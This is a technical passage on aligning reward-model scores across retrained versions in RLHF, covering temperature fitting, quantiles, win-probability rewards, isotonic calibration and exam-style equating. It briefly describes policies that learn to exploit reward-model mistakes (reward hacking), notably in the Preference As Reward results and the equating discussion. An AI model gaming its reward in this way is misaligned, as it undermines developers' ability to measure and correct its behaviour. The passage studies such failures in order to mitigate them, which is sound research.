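The first term depends only on the difference between the scores, and the second only on their sum. For a single pair, the best sum is therefore 0 whatever the margin, and a margin of 1 gives scores of 0.5 and −0.5. Eisenstein and colleagues used this penalty to make the zeros of their ensemble members comparable. Their paper prints it with a plus sign in an objective that training maximizes, which would reward large sums, so the penalty has to be subtracted instead.

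With more than two answers per prompt, the penalty affects the scale as well. If n answers appear in every possible pair, the squared sums add up to

(n − 2) Σ rᵢ² + (Σ rᵢ)².

Making the scores sum to zero removes the second part but not the first, which shrinks whenever the scores move closer together. When the scores of the four example answers sum to zero, the total is 10 under version A and 40 under version B. The penalty therefore pushes the margins down. The effect is slight when λ is small, but it makes the scale depend on λ and on how many answers labelers compare per prompt, which was between four and nine for InstructGPT.

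*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) applies the penalty to a reward model for mathematical reasoning and reports that it helps separate good answers from bad ones more clearly. Since the penalty doesn't act directly on the margin of a single pair, much of any such benefit probably comes from aligning scores across prompts. The midpoint between the scores of a correct and an incorrect solution is a sensible zero for a math problem, because correct answers to every problem can then score above zero.

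*BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tested penalty weights from 0 to 0.1 and left the penalty out of its default configuration. Benchmarks that count correctly ordered pairs can't measure alignment between prompts, so the penalty could align the zeros without improving benchmark results.

### A penalty on the batch average

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposed a looser constraint called batch sum-to-zero regularization, which penalizes the square of the average score in a training batch. Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with scores of 5 and 7 and the other with scores of −7 and −5. The batch average is 0, so there is no penalty, although the prompts' averages are 12 points apart. The per-pair penalty would be 144λ for each prompt.

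Over many random batches, the two methods are more alike than this example suggests. If μ is the overall average score and V is the variance of the pairs' averages, the expected penalty for a batch of B pairs is λ(μ² + V/B). In a batch of 128 pairs, V has less than 1 percent of the weight of μ², so the penalty mainly sets one zero for all prompts and only weakly pulls the prompts' averages together.

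The researchers wanted reward models that work better on unfamiliar answers. They found that ordinary training makes the lengths of the network's internal representations vary too widely, and that their penalty reduces this variation. In models with 8 billion parameters, the penalty raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5 percent. A policy trained with the resulting reward model wrote answers 40 percent shorter and had a 7 percent higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated benchmark. These are good reasons to use the penalty, but none of them involves comparing scores from two versions.

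### How the zero moves in iterated training

Both penalties put the zero at the average quality of the answers in the training pairs. In iterated RLHF, those answers come from a policy that keeps changing.

Suppose the first round compares a with b, and the second compares c with d. With the penalty, the first version scores a and b at −0.5 and 0.5, and the second gives the same scores to c and d. Each policy averages 0 under its own version, although the second policy's answers are 2 points better on version A's scale. Whitening on the current policy's answers has the same flaw, but developers can see that subtraction in their code. With the penalty, the network learns the subtraction, so the raw scores already include it.

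Keeping the old comparisons slows the zero's movement but doesn't stop it. Suppose every round adds the same number of pairs, each new policy is 2 points better than the last, and the network learns a single zero for all prompts. On version A's scale, the policies average 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5, while the training data average 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 after each round. When the version trained in the same round scores each policy, the averages are 0, 1 and 2. The scores rise steadily, but by only half the real gain.

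Developers could avoid this by computing the penalty on a saved set of reference answers. They could mix those answers into every training run and penalize the square of their average score, leaving the scores of the new pairs unconstrained. Zero would then correspond to the average score of the same texts in every version, as in OpenAI's method, although the scale could still change.

### Absolute ratings as targets

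A reward model can instead learn from ratings of individual answers, which set both the zero and the unit. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on ratings with training on preferences, using the same prompts and answers. Annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, then chose between the two answers and recorded how strongly they preferred their choice. After cleaning, the data contained 7,118 pairs.

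Both kinds of training worked about equally well. On RewardBench, a model trained to predict the helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, compared with 91.5 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 92.7 for one that gave more weight to strong preferences. The rating model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so developers can choose a threshold and keep every answer that scores above it. Wang and colleagues recommend Bradley-Terry scores only for comparing answers to the same prompt.

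Their best model lost the rating model's absolute scale. They trained the rating model further with a Bradley-Terry loss, then extrapolated the resulting change in the weights by a factor of about 1.5. The final model reached 94.1 on RewardBench, but the rewards it assigned there ranged from −33.50 to 2.654. The Bradley-Terry loss had no term to keep the rewards near the original ratings, and the extrapolation may have moved them further away.

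Ratings are also coarser than choices. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still agreed on a preference in 45.5 percent of cases. The rating scale can shift when the annotators change. If the next group gives a 3 to answers that the last group would have given a 2, the new version's zero moves by one point, and this shift can't be detected from the scores alone.

The spread of a rating model's scores also depends on the model's accuracy. The best prediction under squared error is the average rating given what the model can detect, so a model that explains a share R² of the variance in ratings produces scores with a standard deviation √R² times that of the ratings. If R² rises from 0.25 to 0.36 between versions, the standard deviation of the scores grows by 20 percent, even with the same raters and answers.

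### What subtracting prompt averages costs

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves prompt offsets free. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether removing them does any harm, using 378 prompts from HelpSteer, an older dataset, with four answers each that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They pooled all the answers and kept the 30 percent with the highest scores, first by raw score and then after subtracting the mean score of each prompt's twelve reference answers. The subtraction never changes the order of answers to the same prompt.

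Selecting answers by raw score gave an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Centering lowered this average for all six main reward models.

| Reward model | Trained on | Selected answers replaced | Average rating of answers added | Average rating of answers removed | Change in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.333 |
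| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.264 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.148 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.150 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.128 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.066 |

The change in the mean rating of the selected answers is the share of answers replaced multiplied by the difference in mean rating between the answers added and removed. For the first model, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. Centering selected fewer answers from prompts with good answers and more from prompts with poor ones. Depending on the model, the third of prompts with the best-rated answers lost 29 to 102 of the 454 selected answers, while the worst third gained 28 to 91.

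The losses appeared at every selection rate from 10 to 70 percent. Two language models acting as judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, lost 0.098 and 0.215 points. For five of the six reward models, centering also reduced how much of the important content news summaries covered, though one of these drops was too small to distinguish from chance. On a test of whether answers follow precise instructions, compliance fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six.

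Sampling error explains only a small part of the loss. Using twelve references instead of one cuts the error variance to a twelfth, but in a separate run it reduced the loss by at most about 0.06 points, and not at all for the first model in the table. The researchers also tried subtracting only a fraction of each reference mean, and chose the fraction that worked best on half of the prompts. That fraction was zero in every case but one, where it was 0.1.

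### Why a free offset can be informative

The loss doesn't constrain a prompt's average score, but what the network learns about features such as correctness from comparing answers to the same prompt carries over to that average. The three models trained on pairs lost 0.15 to 0.33 points from centering, so their prompt averages must have carried information about quality.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured this by splitting each prompt's answers into two halves. The reward models' average scores for one half correlated with the human ratings of the other half at 0.22 to 0.31. The human ratings of the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models' scores provided much of the information that another set of human ratings would have.

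A simple model shows when subtraction helps. Let each prompt's average score be q + o, where q is the real quality of its answers and o is an arbitrary offset. Their variances across prompts are Q and O, and the two are unrelated. Someone who compares raw scores across prompts has an error variance of O. Subtracting the mean of m references removes o, but it also removes q and adds sampling error, so the error variance becomes

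Q + w²/m.

Centering therefore helps only if O is larger than this. Otherwise it removes more information than noise.

Comparing retrained versions can help estimate how large Q is relative to O. If two versions have the same q but independent offsets with the same variance, the correlation between their prompt averages on saved answers is Q / (Q + O). A correlation above 0.5 would mean that Q is larger than O, so keeping the raw averages would be better than removing them. But versions built on the same base model may share some of their arbitrary offsets, which would make the correlation too high.

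Training can also make the averages more informative. In the experiment described earlier, a network trained on each prompt's correct average rating selected better answers than one whose loss ignored the averages. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained a network on averages shuffled between prompts. With 1.7 billion parameters, the network trained on the correct averages selected answers rated 0.111 points higher than the one trained on shuffled averages. With 0.6 billion, the difference was 0.122. So the benefit came from matching the ratings to the right prompts, not merely from having a target for the average.

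Another experiment used networks of 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2. The network trained on the ratings, including their correct averages, selected answers rated 0.180 points higher than those the Bradley-Terry network selected. It ordered answers to the same prompt correctly only 1.3 percentage points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

Centering doesn't affect comparisons between two policies on the same prompts with one version of the reward model, because it subtracts the same amount from both policies' scores on each prompt. It matters when developers select training data across prompts, although the effect on the final policy may be small. In a preliminary test, policies trained on answers selected with raw and with centered scores did about equally well, each winning 50 to 51 percent of comparisons with the starting model.

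### Thresholds and retrained models

Even with a single version, a score threshold can keep a different share of answers on new prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold that kept 30 percent of the answers in one half of HelpSteer. The same threshold kept 26 to 35 percent of those in the other half and, for five of the six reward models, 46 to 60 percent of those in HelpSteer2.

The threshold was still meaningful for those five models, since the answers it kept from HelpSteer2 had average ratings of 3.19 to 3.37, close to the 3.17 to 3.38 on the original half. The two datasets had different raters and rating procedures, so the ratings may not be fully comparable, but much of the increase could reflect better answers. A developer who saw the share of accepted answers double after retraining would also have to consider whether the answers had improved, as well as whether the new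 version might have a different zero.

Retraining also changed the order of many answers. The researchers lost the weights of some of their 1.7-billion-parameter networks and trained replacements with the same settings. For pairs of answers to the same prompt, the replacements' order matched the originals' only 81 to 85 percent of the time. The original networks ordered about 66 percent of pairs correctly, so two such networks with unrelated mistakes would match on about 55 percent. The originals and replacements therefore shared most of their mistakes, but roughly one pair in six still switched order, and subtracting reference scores can't restore the original order of those pairs.

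## What does converting scores to win probabilities restore?

Subtracting a reference score leaves version B's centered scores twice as large as version A's. Developers can remove this difference in scale by measuring how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer at a given score margin, then reporting that probability instead of a score. A 70 percent chance that people prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer means the same thing under any version whose probabilities are accurate.

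### Fitting a temperature

The usual method needs human comparisons that the reward model didn't train on. Developers keep the model fixed and look for the one number T, called the temperature, that minimizes the average of

−log σ((r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) / T).

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the temperature T as the only parameter left to learn. The margins shrink when T is above 1 and grow when it is below 1.

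In the running example, suppose people prefer the better of two neighboring answers 73.1 percent of the time. Version A gives these pairs a margin of 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so T = 1. Version B gives them a margin of 2, so T = 2. Halving B's margins makes its predictions match A's for every pair of the four answers.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a related method, Platt scaling, which fits σ(a·r + b) to quality labels for single answers. Margins don't need the constant b, because swapping the two answers reverses the margin's sign and the two probabilities must add up to 1, which requires b = 0. Unlike margins, single scores still contain the prompt offsets. According to the guide, the same score may stand for different quality on a coding question and a creative writing prompt, so one fit for all prompts can't be right for both.

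*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that a temperature changes how confident the predictions are but not the ranking, so it can't repair version C. If people choose as A predicts and each of the six pairs is equally common in the held-out data, the best temperature for C is about 2.97. That is well above the best temperature for B, because shrinking all the margins reduces the penalty for C's misranking of b and c. Even at that temperature, C predicts that b beats a 79 percent of the time and c beats a 66 percent of the time, when the true figures are 73 and 88 percent.

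A high temperature can thus mean either a stretched scale or many mistakes. The loss after fitting, which is 0.445 for both A and B and 0.549 for C, distinguishes the two cases.

The fit also needs enough comparisons. If every comparison is between neighboring answers, the standard error of T is about 7 percent with 1,000 comparisons and 2 percent with 11,000. Lin and colleagues used 11,026 pairs to fit a temperature for each reward model, and tested the predictions on 11,535 pairs with different prompts. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error would have been nearly as large as the 8 percent difference in scale between their random seeds.

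Another of their tests suggests how much a single scaling factor can correct. For each of three seeds, they rescaled a model trained with the APLOT loss on ordinary labels to match the average margin of one trained on smoothed labels. On new prompts, the averages still agreed to within about 1 percent. The researchers then edited answers to change their length, tone or agreement with the user. These edits changed the smoothed-label models' scores about 8 percent less than they changed the rescaled models' scores. Two versions can therefore have the same average margin and still differ in how much they reward a longer answer.

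### From margins to a predicted win rate

To score a whole policy, developers save one reference answer to each prompt, written by a fixed reference policy. The predicted win rate is then

average over prompts of σ((r(x, policy's answer) − r(x, reference answer)) / T).

Prompt offsets cancel as before, and dividing by T removes the scale. In the example, suppose the reference policy always writes a, and the old and new policies always write c.

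| Policy and version | Average score | Centered average | Win rate without a temperature | Win rate with the fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy under A | 2 | 2 | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| New policy under B | 9 | 4 | 98.2% | 88.1% |

The false gain shrinks at each step and disappears in the last column.

The comparisons used for fitting should resemble the ones in the formula. A version that gave every answer the same score would predict 50 percent for every pair. Those predictions would be perfectly calibrated on randomly ordered pairs, where the first answer wins half the time, but they would also give every policy a win rate of 50 percent, however good it was. Any reward model that misses some of the differences people notice has a milder form of this problem. Developers can check for it by including comparisons between the policy's answers and the reference answers.

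### Noisier raters change the unit

The temperature puts the scores on a scale set by the raters who made the held-out choices. Suppose a new group of raters is half as attentive, and only 62.2 percent choose the better of two neighboring answers. The best temperature is now 2 for version A and 4 for version B.

If the developers fitted A to the old raters' comparisons and B to the new raters', the win probability of a policy that always writes c would drop from 88.1 to 73.1 percent, although neither its answers nor their quality had changed. They can avoid this by fitting every version to the same set of comparisons. Either group's comparisons would do, because A and B give matching probabilities with both.

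When several groups of raters contribute, developers can also estimate each group's noise separately. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) divides the margin by a temperature learned for each group, and averages the temperatures when a choice reflects more than one group. Doubling all scores and temperatures leaves every prediction the same, so developers still have to pick one group as the standard.

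One temperature can't undo the effect of accidental clicks, which needs a curve of a different shape.

### Quantiles among the reference answers

A quantile doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, and computing it requires no human comparisons. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2024) replaces an answer's score with the share of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. If the reference policy writes a, b, c and d equally often, their quantiles are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 under both versions A and B. Under version C, the quantiles of b and c are swapped. Any increasing transformation of the scores leaves the quantiles unchanged, even if the transformation differs from prompt to prompt.

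The average quantile of a policy's answers is its win rate against the reference policy when the answer with the higher reward score always wins. This win rate is not the share of people who would prefer the policy's answers. For example, if the policy always writes b and the reference policy always writes a, b wins every comparison, even though version A predicts that only 73 percent of people would prefer it.

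Quantiles also discard the distances between scores. Version A scores answers g and h at 6 and 7, above all four reference answers, so each has a quantile of 1. An answer that scored 3.01, barely above d, would also have a quantile of 1.

For training, quantiles have a useful property. When ties are rare, the reference policy's own quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or the reward model. If the reference policy is also the starting model, the constant Z in the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes

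Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the exact value of this constant to fit the policy to the rewards of individual answers, without comparing pairs.

Because the quantiles are spread evenly under every version, developers don't need to retune β after a swap. At β = 0.1, the best policy always has an average quantile of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 1.30. But the 0.90 doesn't measure progress, because a reward model that ranked the answers at random would produce a policy with the same average.

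Balashankar and colleagues tested quantile rewards on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on Reddit summaries, using a separate model as the judge. Policies trained on plain quantiles did about as well as those from the best existing methods. When they also adapted the quantiles to best-of-n selection, win rates rose by up to 3 to 8 percent.

### Training on the logarithm of a win probability

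An earlier method keeps some information about distance. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if people would prefer it to a reference answer. They want a policy that writes what the starting model would write if it had to be good, which means multiplying π₀(y) by the probability that y is good, raised to the power 1/β. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies π₀(y) by exp(reward/β). The two match if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

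reward = log σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

The transformed reward flattens out for answers that are already much better than the reference. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another 99.9 percent. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't distinguish two such answers reliably, so the smaller factor seems safer.

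The researchers trained 220-million-parameter reward models on Anthropic's preference data and used them to train a small PaLM 2 model with PPO. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores as the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was the score of a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". The transformed reward gave higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence, according to both a larger reward model and a PaLM 2 judge. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so the PaLM 2 result is more independent.

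Neither half of the transformation worked alone. Centering alone made no difference, as expected, because offsets don't affect the best policy. Applying log σ to uncentered scores did worse than leaving them raw, because a prompt's offset determines where its rewards flatten out. Under version A, for example, log σ gives d a reward 0.078 higher than c's. If retraining added 6 to every score for that prompt, the difference would fall to 0.0002, and the policy would gain almost no reward by preferring d.

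The transformation also changes the result of adding several rewards. Wang and colleagues compare two answers. One beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90 percent of the time each, and the other beats them 45 and 99 percent of the time, respectively. The raw margins have the same sum for both answers, but summing the logarithms of the win probabilities favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 at β = 1. Developers who keep several versions of one reward model could sum log probabilities in the same way to favor answers that score above the reference under every version.

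### Preference As Reward

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* proposes to train on the win probability itself. Its method, Preference As Reward (PAR), samples M reference answers to each prompt and uses

reward = (1/M) Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference i)).

The reward lies between 0 and 1. When T = 1, its average during training is a predicted win rate, which developers can read directly from the training curve.

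In the main experiment, the researchers trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over about 33,000 prompts, each with ten reference answers. They used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the resulting policies with the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusting for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Whitened with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
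| Log-sigmoid of the centered score | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

The gap looks so large because the comparison was made at the end of training, when the policy trained on raw scores had already learned to exploit the reward model. PAR had only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly kept the win rate high for longer, which makes it easier to decide when to stop training. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten, but a sigmoid without centering did much worse.

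The benefits were smaller with GRPO, which has no critic for large rewards to destabilize. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained with GRPO, raw scores did slightly better than PAR, with a final win rate of about 84 percent compared with 81.

PAR and the log-sigmoid reward both remove the offset, but neither includes a fitted temperature. With a as the reference, replacing version A with version B increases PAR's reward gap between a and b from 0.23 to 0.38 and shrinks the gap between c and d from 0.07 to 0.02. With raw scores, both gaps would double. The swap would therefore shift effort toward fixing bad answers and away from improving good ones. Dividing B's margins by 2 before applying the sigmoid prevents this.

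### Calibrating to a small set of trusted labels

Developers who fit a temperature assume that the true win rate follows a logistic curve, while isotonic regression requires only that the win rate never falls as the margin grows. Suppose they sort their comparisons by margin into four equal groups, from smallest to largest, and people agree with the reward model 55, 70, 66 and 90 percent of the time. Because the second and third groups are out of order, isotonic regression merges them and gives both their average, 68 percent.

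The probabilities from an isotonic fit depend only on the order of the margins. If retraining stretches large margins more than small ones, a single temperature can't correct the change, but a new isotonic fit to the same comparisons gives the same probabilities as before. Unlike quantiles, these probabilities still reflect how strongly people prefer one answer. However, the isotonic fit needs more labels, and the data don't determine the curve beyond the largest observed margin.

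Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, used isotonic regression to calibrate GPT-4.1 nano, a cheap language model judge that rated every answer on its own. They compared five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the study tests agreement with a stronger model, not with people. Calibration cut the typical error in a policy's average rating from 0.083 to 0.023 on a scale from 0 to 1.

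Without calibration, the 95 percent confidence intervals missed the true average in all 50 repetitions. Intervals that allowed for uncertainty in the calibration contained the true average about 95 percent of the time. With 1,000 prompts and trusted labels for 5 percent of them, that uncertainty made up about 90 percent of the total variance.

The researchers fitted the curve on one policy's answers and tested whether it held for the other four. The test compares the curve's predictions with a small sample of trusted labels for each policy, and they recommend 50 to 200 labels. If the two match on average, developers can keep using the curve for that policy. Three of the four policies passed, including one based on a much larger model. The fourth had instructions to write unhelpful answers, and the calibrated judge overrated it by 0.31.

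The same test would work for a retrained reward model. Developers could fit each version to one set of human comparisons, then collect a few new comparisons for each new policy to check whether the fit still holds.

### Does calibration last as the policy changes?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* warns that reinforcement learning shifts the distribution of rewards, which invalidates a mapping fitted to earlier checkpoints. The best direct measurement suggests the problem is less severe, but it covers correct answers in mathematics, not human preferences.

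In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) used a judge built by their company, FuturixAI, that estimates the probability that a final answer is correct. They fitted the two constants of Platt scaling to 1,024 labeled answers from four other language models, then froze the constants and trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. They used an answer key that the judge never saw to determine which of the policy's 25,600 answers were right.

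The judge's expected calibration error was 0.074. This measure sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers. The error was 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying language model but took its probabilities directly from the next word. Throughout training, the first judge's average prediction stayed 4 to 6 percentage points too low. Such a steady error nearly cancels when developers compare checkpoints.

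The judge's error changed with the prompts. On 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed, the judge predicted that 28 percent of the policy's answers were correct, when only 17 percent were. Moving from the full training set to these problems would therefore shift the error by about 16 points. The constants also worked poorly on code, with a calibration error of 0.142. Refitting them on 100 labeled coding answers reduced this to 0.090.

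Agnihotri and Kapoor also show why developers shouldn't apply a sigmoid to a single raw score. For a widely used reward model trained on preferences, σ(r) averaged 0.90 on a set of answers, but only 47 percent of them were correct.

Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of wins in the calibration set while keeping it at about 51 percent in the test set. With only 30 percent wins in the calibration set, their estimates were 0.14 too low. In iterated RLHF, a set of old comparisons can similarly have too few wins once the policy starts to beat the reference more often.

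*Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026), a study of language models that choose between given options, found that temperatures fitted on one set of questions didn't always transfer to another. The researchers therefore raised any temperature below 1 to 1, so that calibration could never make a model more confident. This is sensible for models that tend to be overconfident, but it wouldn't suit reward models, because a version with half of A's margins needs a temperature of 0.5 to agree with A.

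The evidence is thinner for preferences. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* compared the reward model's predicted win rates during policy training with those from DeepSeek-V3. The two moved together until the predicted rate reached about 80 percent, a score margin of only 1.4, and then diverged. Developers who see a predicted win rate of 95 percent late in training should therefore confirm it with new comparisons.

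### Averages, ceilings and the choice of reference

Developers can't calculate a win rate from average scores alone, because the average of several sigmoids isn't the sigmoid of the average. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1 point above the reference on version A's scale, while another's score 6 points above it on half the prompts and 2 points below it on the other half. The second policy has the higher average margin, 2 points compared with 1, but its predicted win rate is 56 percent, compared with 73 percent for the first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* points out that maximizing the score can differ from maximizing the chance of winning, even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Developers therefore need to save the scores of individual answers.

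Win rates also compress score differences near 0 and 100 percent. A rise from 99 to 99.9 percent is less than one percentage point, but it corresponds to a difference of 2.3 logits, more than the distance between a and c under version A.

This can hide a disagreement between versions. Version A scores the new answer h at 7, and B scores it at 25, which is equivalent to 10 on A's scale. With a as the reference, both versions give h a win rate above 99.9 percent. With d as the reference, A predicts 98.2 percent and B predicts 99.9 percent. A stronger reference policy makes such differences visible again, but win rates against it aren't comparable with those against the earlier reference.

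The choice of reference matters even more when preferences form a cycle. If the three groups of people in the example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* are made equal in size, two-thirds of choices favor y2 over y1, two-thirds favor y1 over y3, and two-thirds favor y3 over y2. If the old policy always writes y1 and the new one always writes y2, the win rate against a reference policy that writes y3 falls from 67 to 33 percent. Against a reference policy that writes y1, it rises from 50 to 67 percent.

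A reward model trained equally on all three pairs would give the answers the same score and predict a 50 percent win probability for each pair. Changing the temperature can't fix this, because zero margin divided by any temperature is still zero.

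## When can shared test items link two versions, and when can no rescaling do it?

Fitting a temperature requires human comparisons, which cost money and may go out of date as the policy changes. Exam boards convert marks from one paper to another without asking anyone to judge the answers again. Their method also works for reward models, as long as both versions have scored some of the same answers.

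An exam board that sets a new paper every year needs to know which mark on the new paper is worth the same as, say, 37 on the old one. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, call finding that mark "equating". A higher average this year may mean that the paper is easier or that the candidates are better. Boards separate these explanations by putting some of the same questions, known as anchor items, in both papers.

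Retraining a reward model raises the same problem, since a higher average could come from a better policy or from a version that gives the same answers higher scores. Here the anchor items are a fixed set of prompts and answers that every version scores. Few students would agree to sit two exams, but a reward model can score as many saved answers as the developers like.

### The mean-sigma link

Suppose that version A's scores for the anchors equal B's multiplied by a positive slope, plus an intercept. Then A's mean equals the slope times B's mean, plus the intercept. A's standard deviation equals the slope times B's, because adding a constant doesn't change the spread. Solving these two equations gives

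slope = s_A / s_B and intercept = m_A − slope × m_B,

where m and s are each version's mean and standard deviation on the anchors. This is the mean-sigma link. Cook and Eignor, in *IRT Equating Methods* (1991), apply it to 20 exam questions whose difficulties had means of 0.76 and 0.43 in two separate fits, with standard deviations of 1.06 and 0.97. The slope is 1.09 and the intercept 0.29. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used the same link to join separately fitted batches of benchmark questions, with language models that had answered every question as the shared test-takers.

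With answers a, b, c and d as anchors, version A's scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and version B's have a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.24. The slope is therefore 1.12 / 2.24 = 0.5, and the intercept is 1.5 − 0.5 × 8 = −2.5. The new policy's average of 9 under B becomes 0.5 × 9 − 2.5 = 2, the same as the old policy's average under A. Whitening both versions on the same saved answers makes the same correction, but the link gives the result in A's units, so if A's margins were in logits, the linked margins are too.

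Cook and Eignor use a simpler link for the Rasch model, which gives a candidate a probability of σ(ability − difficulty) of answering a question correctly. They fix the slope at 1 and only add a constant. The Rasch formula is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person's ability and a question's difficulty in place of two answers' scores, so adding a constant would be enough if every version learned the ideal margins. It isn't enough for versions A and B, where subtracting the 6.5-point difference between their anchor means turns the new policy's 9 into 2.5.

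Version C has the same mean and standard deviation on the anchors as B, so its link has the same slope and intercept. The link converts C's scores for a, b, c and d to 0, 2, 1 and 3, whereas version A gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, so b still ranks above c after linking. A policy that always writes b would get a linked score of 2, although A scores it at 1. As with whitening, developers would notice the problem only by comparing the scores one by one.

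Cook and Eignor list symmetry among the requirements for equating, meaning that the conversion must be the same whichever form serves as the base. Regression does not meet this requirement. The line that predicts A's scores from C's has a slope equal to the mean-sigma slope times the correlation between the versions, or 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Regression converts d's score of 3 under A to 10.4 on C's scale, then converts 10.4 back to 2.46, whereas the mean-sigma link returns 3. Regression is better for predicting the score A would give a single answer, but it pulls every score toward the anchors' average, which makes a good policy look less good.

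Equated scores must also be interchangeable. Cook and Eignor quote the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who held that two tests are equated only if it makes no difference to any examinee which one they take. Reward model versions will rarely meet this standard, because a policy that exploits a mistake in version A gets a higher score from A than from a version without the mistake, even if the two agree on every anchor. Benton and Carroll use "linking" for the same calculations with a weaker interpretation, and that term suits reward models better.

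### Curved links and reversed pairs

A straight line fits badly if retraining stretches one part of the scale more than another. Answers g and h from the section on whitening score 6 and 7 under version A, and 17 and 25 under B. Adding them to the anchors lowers the mean-sigma slope to 0.37 and converts B's score of 17 for g to 4.9, more than a point below its score under A.

An isotonic link can be any curve that never falls. On these six anchors, it reproduces A's scores exactly. With straight lines between the anchors, it would convert a B score of 21 to 6.5. The anchors provide no data for B scores above 25.

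Even an isotonic link can't convert C's scores into A's. In order of C's scores, the original anchors are a, c, b and d, and A scores them at 0, 2, 1 and 3. An isotonic curve can't decrease between c and b, so the best fit gives both of them 1.5, which ties two items that A and C rank in opposite orders.

If two versions rank even one pair of responses in opposite orders, no increasing function can convert one version's scores into the other's. Suppose that r(y1) > r(y2) but r′(y1) < r′(y2), and that some increasing function h satisfies h(r′(y)) = r(y) for every response y. Since h is increasing, h(r′(y1)) < h(r′(y2)), so r(y1) < r(y2), which contradicts the first assumption. The argument applies to linear rescaling, temperature scaling and quantile matching as well as to nonlinear curves.

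A function that decreases in places could match the four anchors by converting 7 to 2 and 9 to 1. But it would also convert every other 9 to a lower score than every 7, which makes no sense unless C is wrong about all such answers. If two answers have the same score under C but different scores under A, no function of C's scores can reproduce A's scores.

This argument applies only to pairs of answers to the same prompt. When answers to different prompts change order, one prompt's offset may have changed, and a separate link for each prompt could restore the order.

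### A separate link for each prompt

Prompt offsets distort a single mean-sigma link for many prompts, just as they distort whitening. Developers can prevent this the same way, by subtracting each prompt's anchor average before calculating the slope. They can then calculate an intercept for each prompt from its own anchors. But this doesn't help with new prompts, which have no scores from the old version, or with a scale that varies between prompts.

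*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in search. The researchers had a language model compare documents found for the same query, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to its judgments. Each query's scores had their own zero and spread. To link scores across queries, they asked the model the same five yes-or-no questions about every document, from the easiest, whether its topic was related to the query, to the hardest, whether it treated the topic in depth.

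They then used item response theory, the branch of statistics that estimates candidates' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. The documents are the candidates and the five criteria are the exam. The probability that a document passes a criterion is

σ(γ(τθ + α − β)),

where θ is the document's Bradley-Terry score, β is the criterion's difficulty and γ is how sharply it separates good documents from bad ones. All queries share β and γ. The scale τ and the offset α belong to a single query, and the fit chooses them so that the predicted passes match the observed ones.

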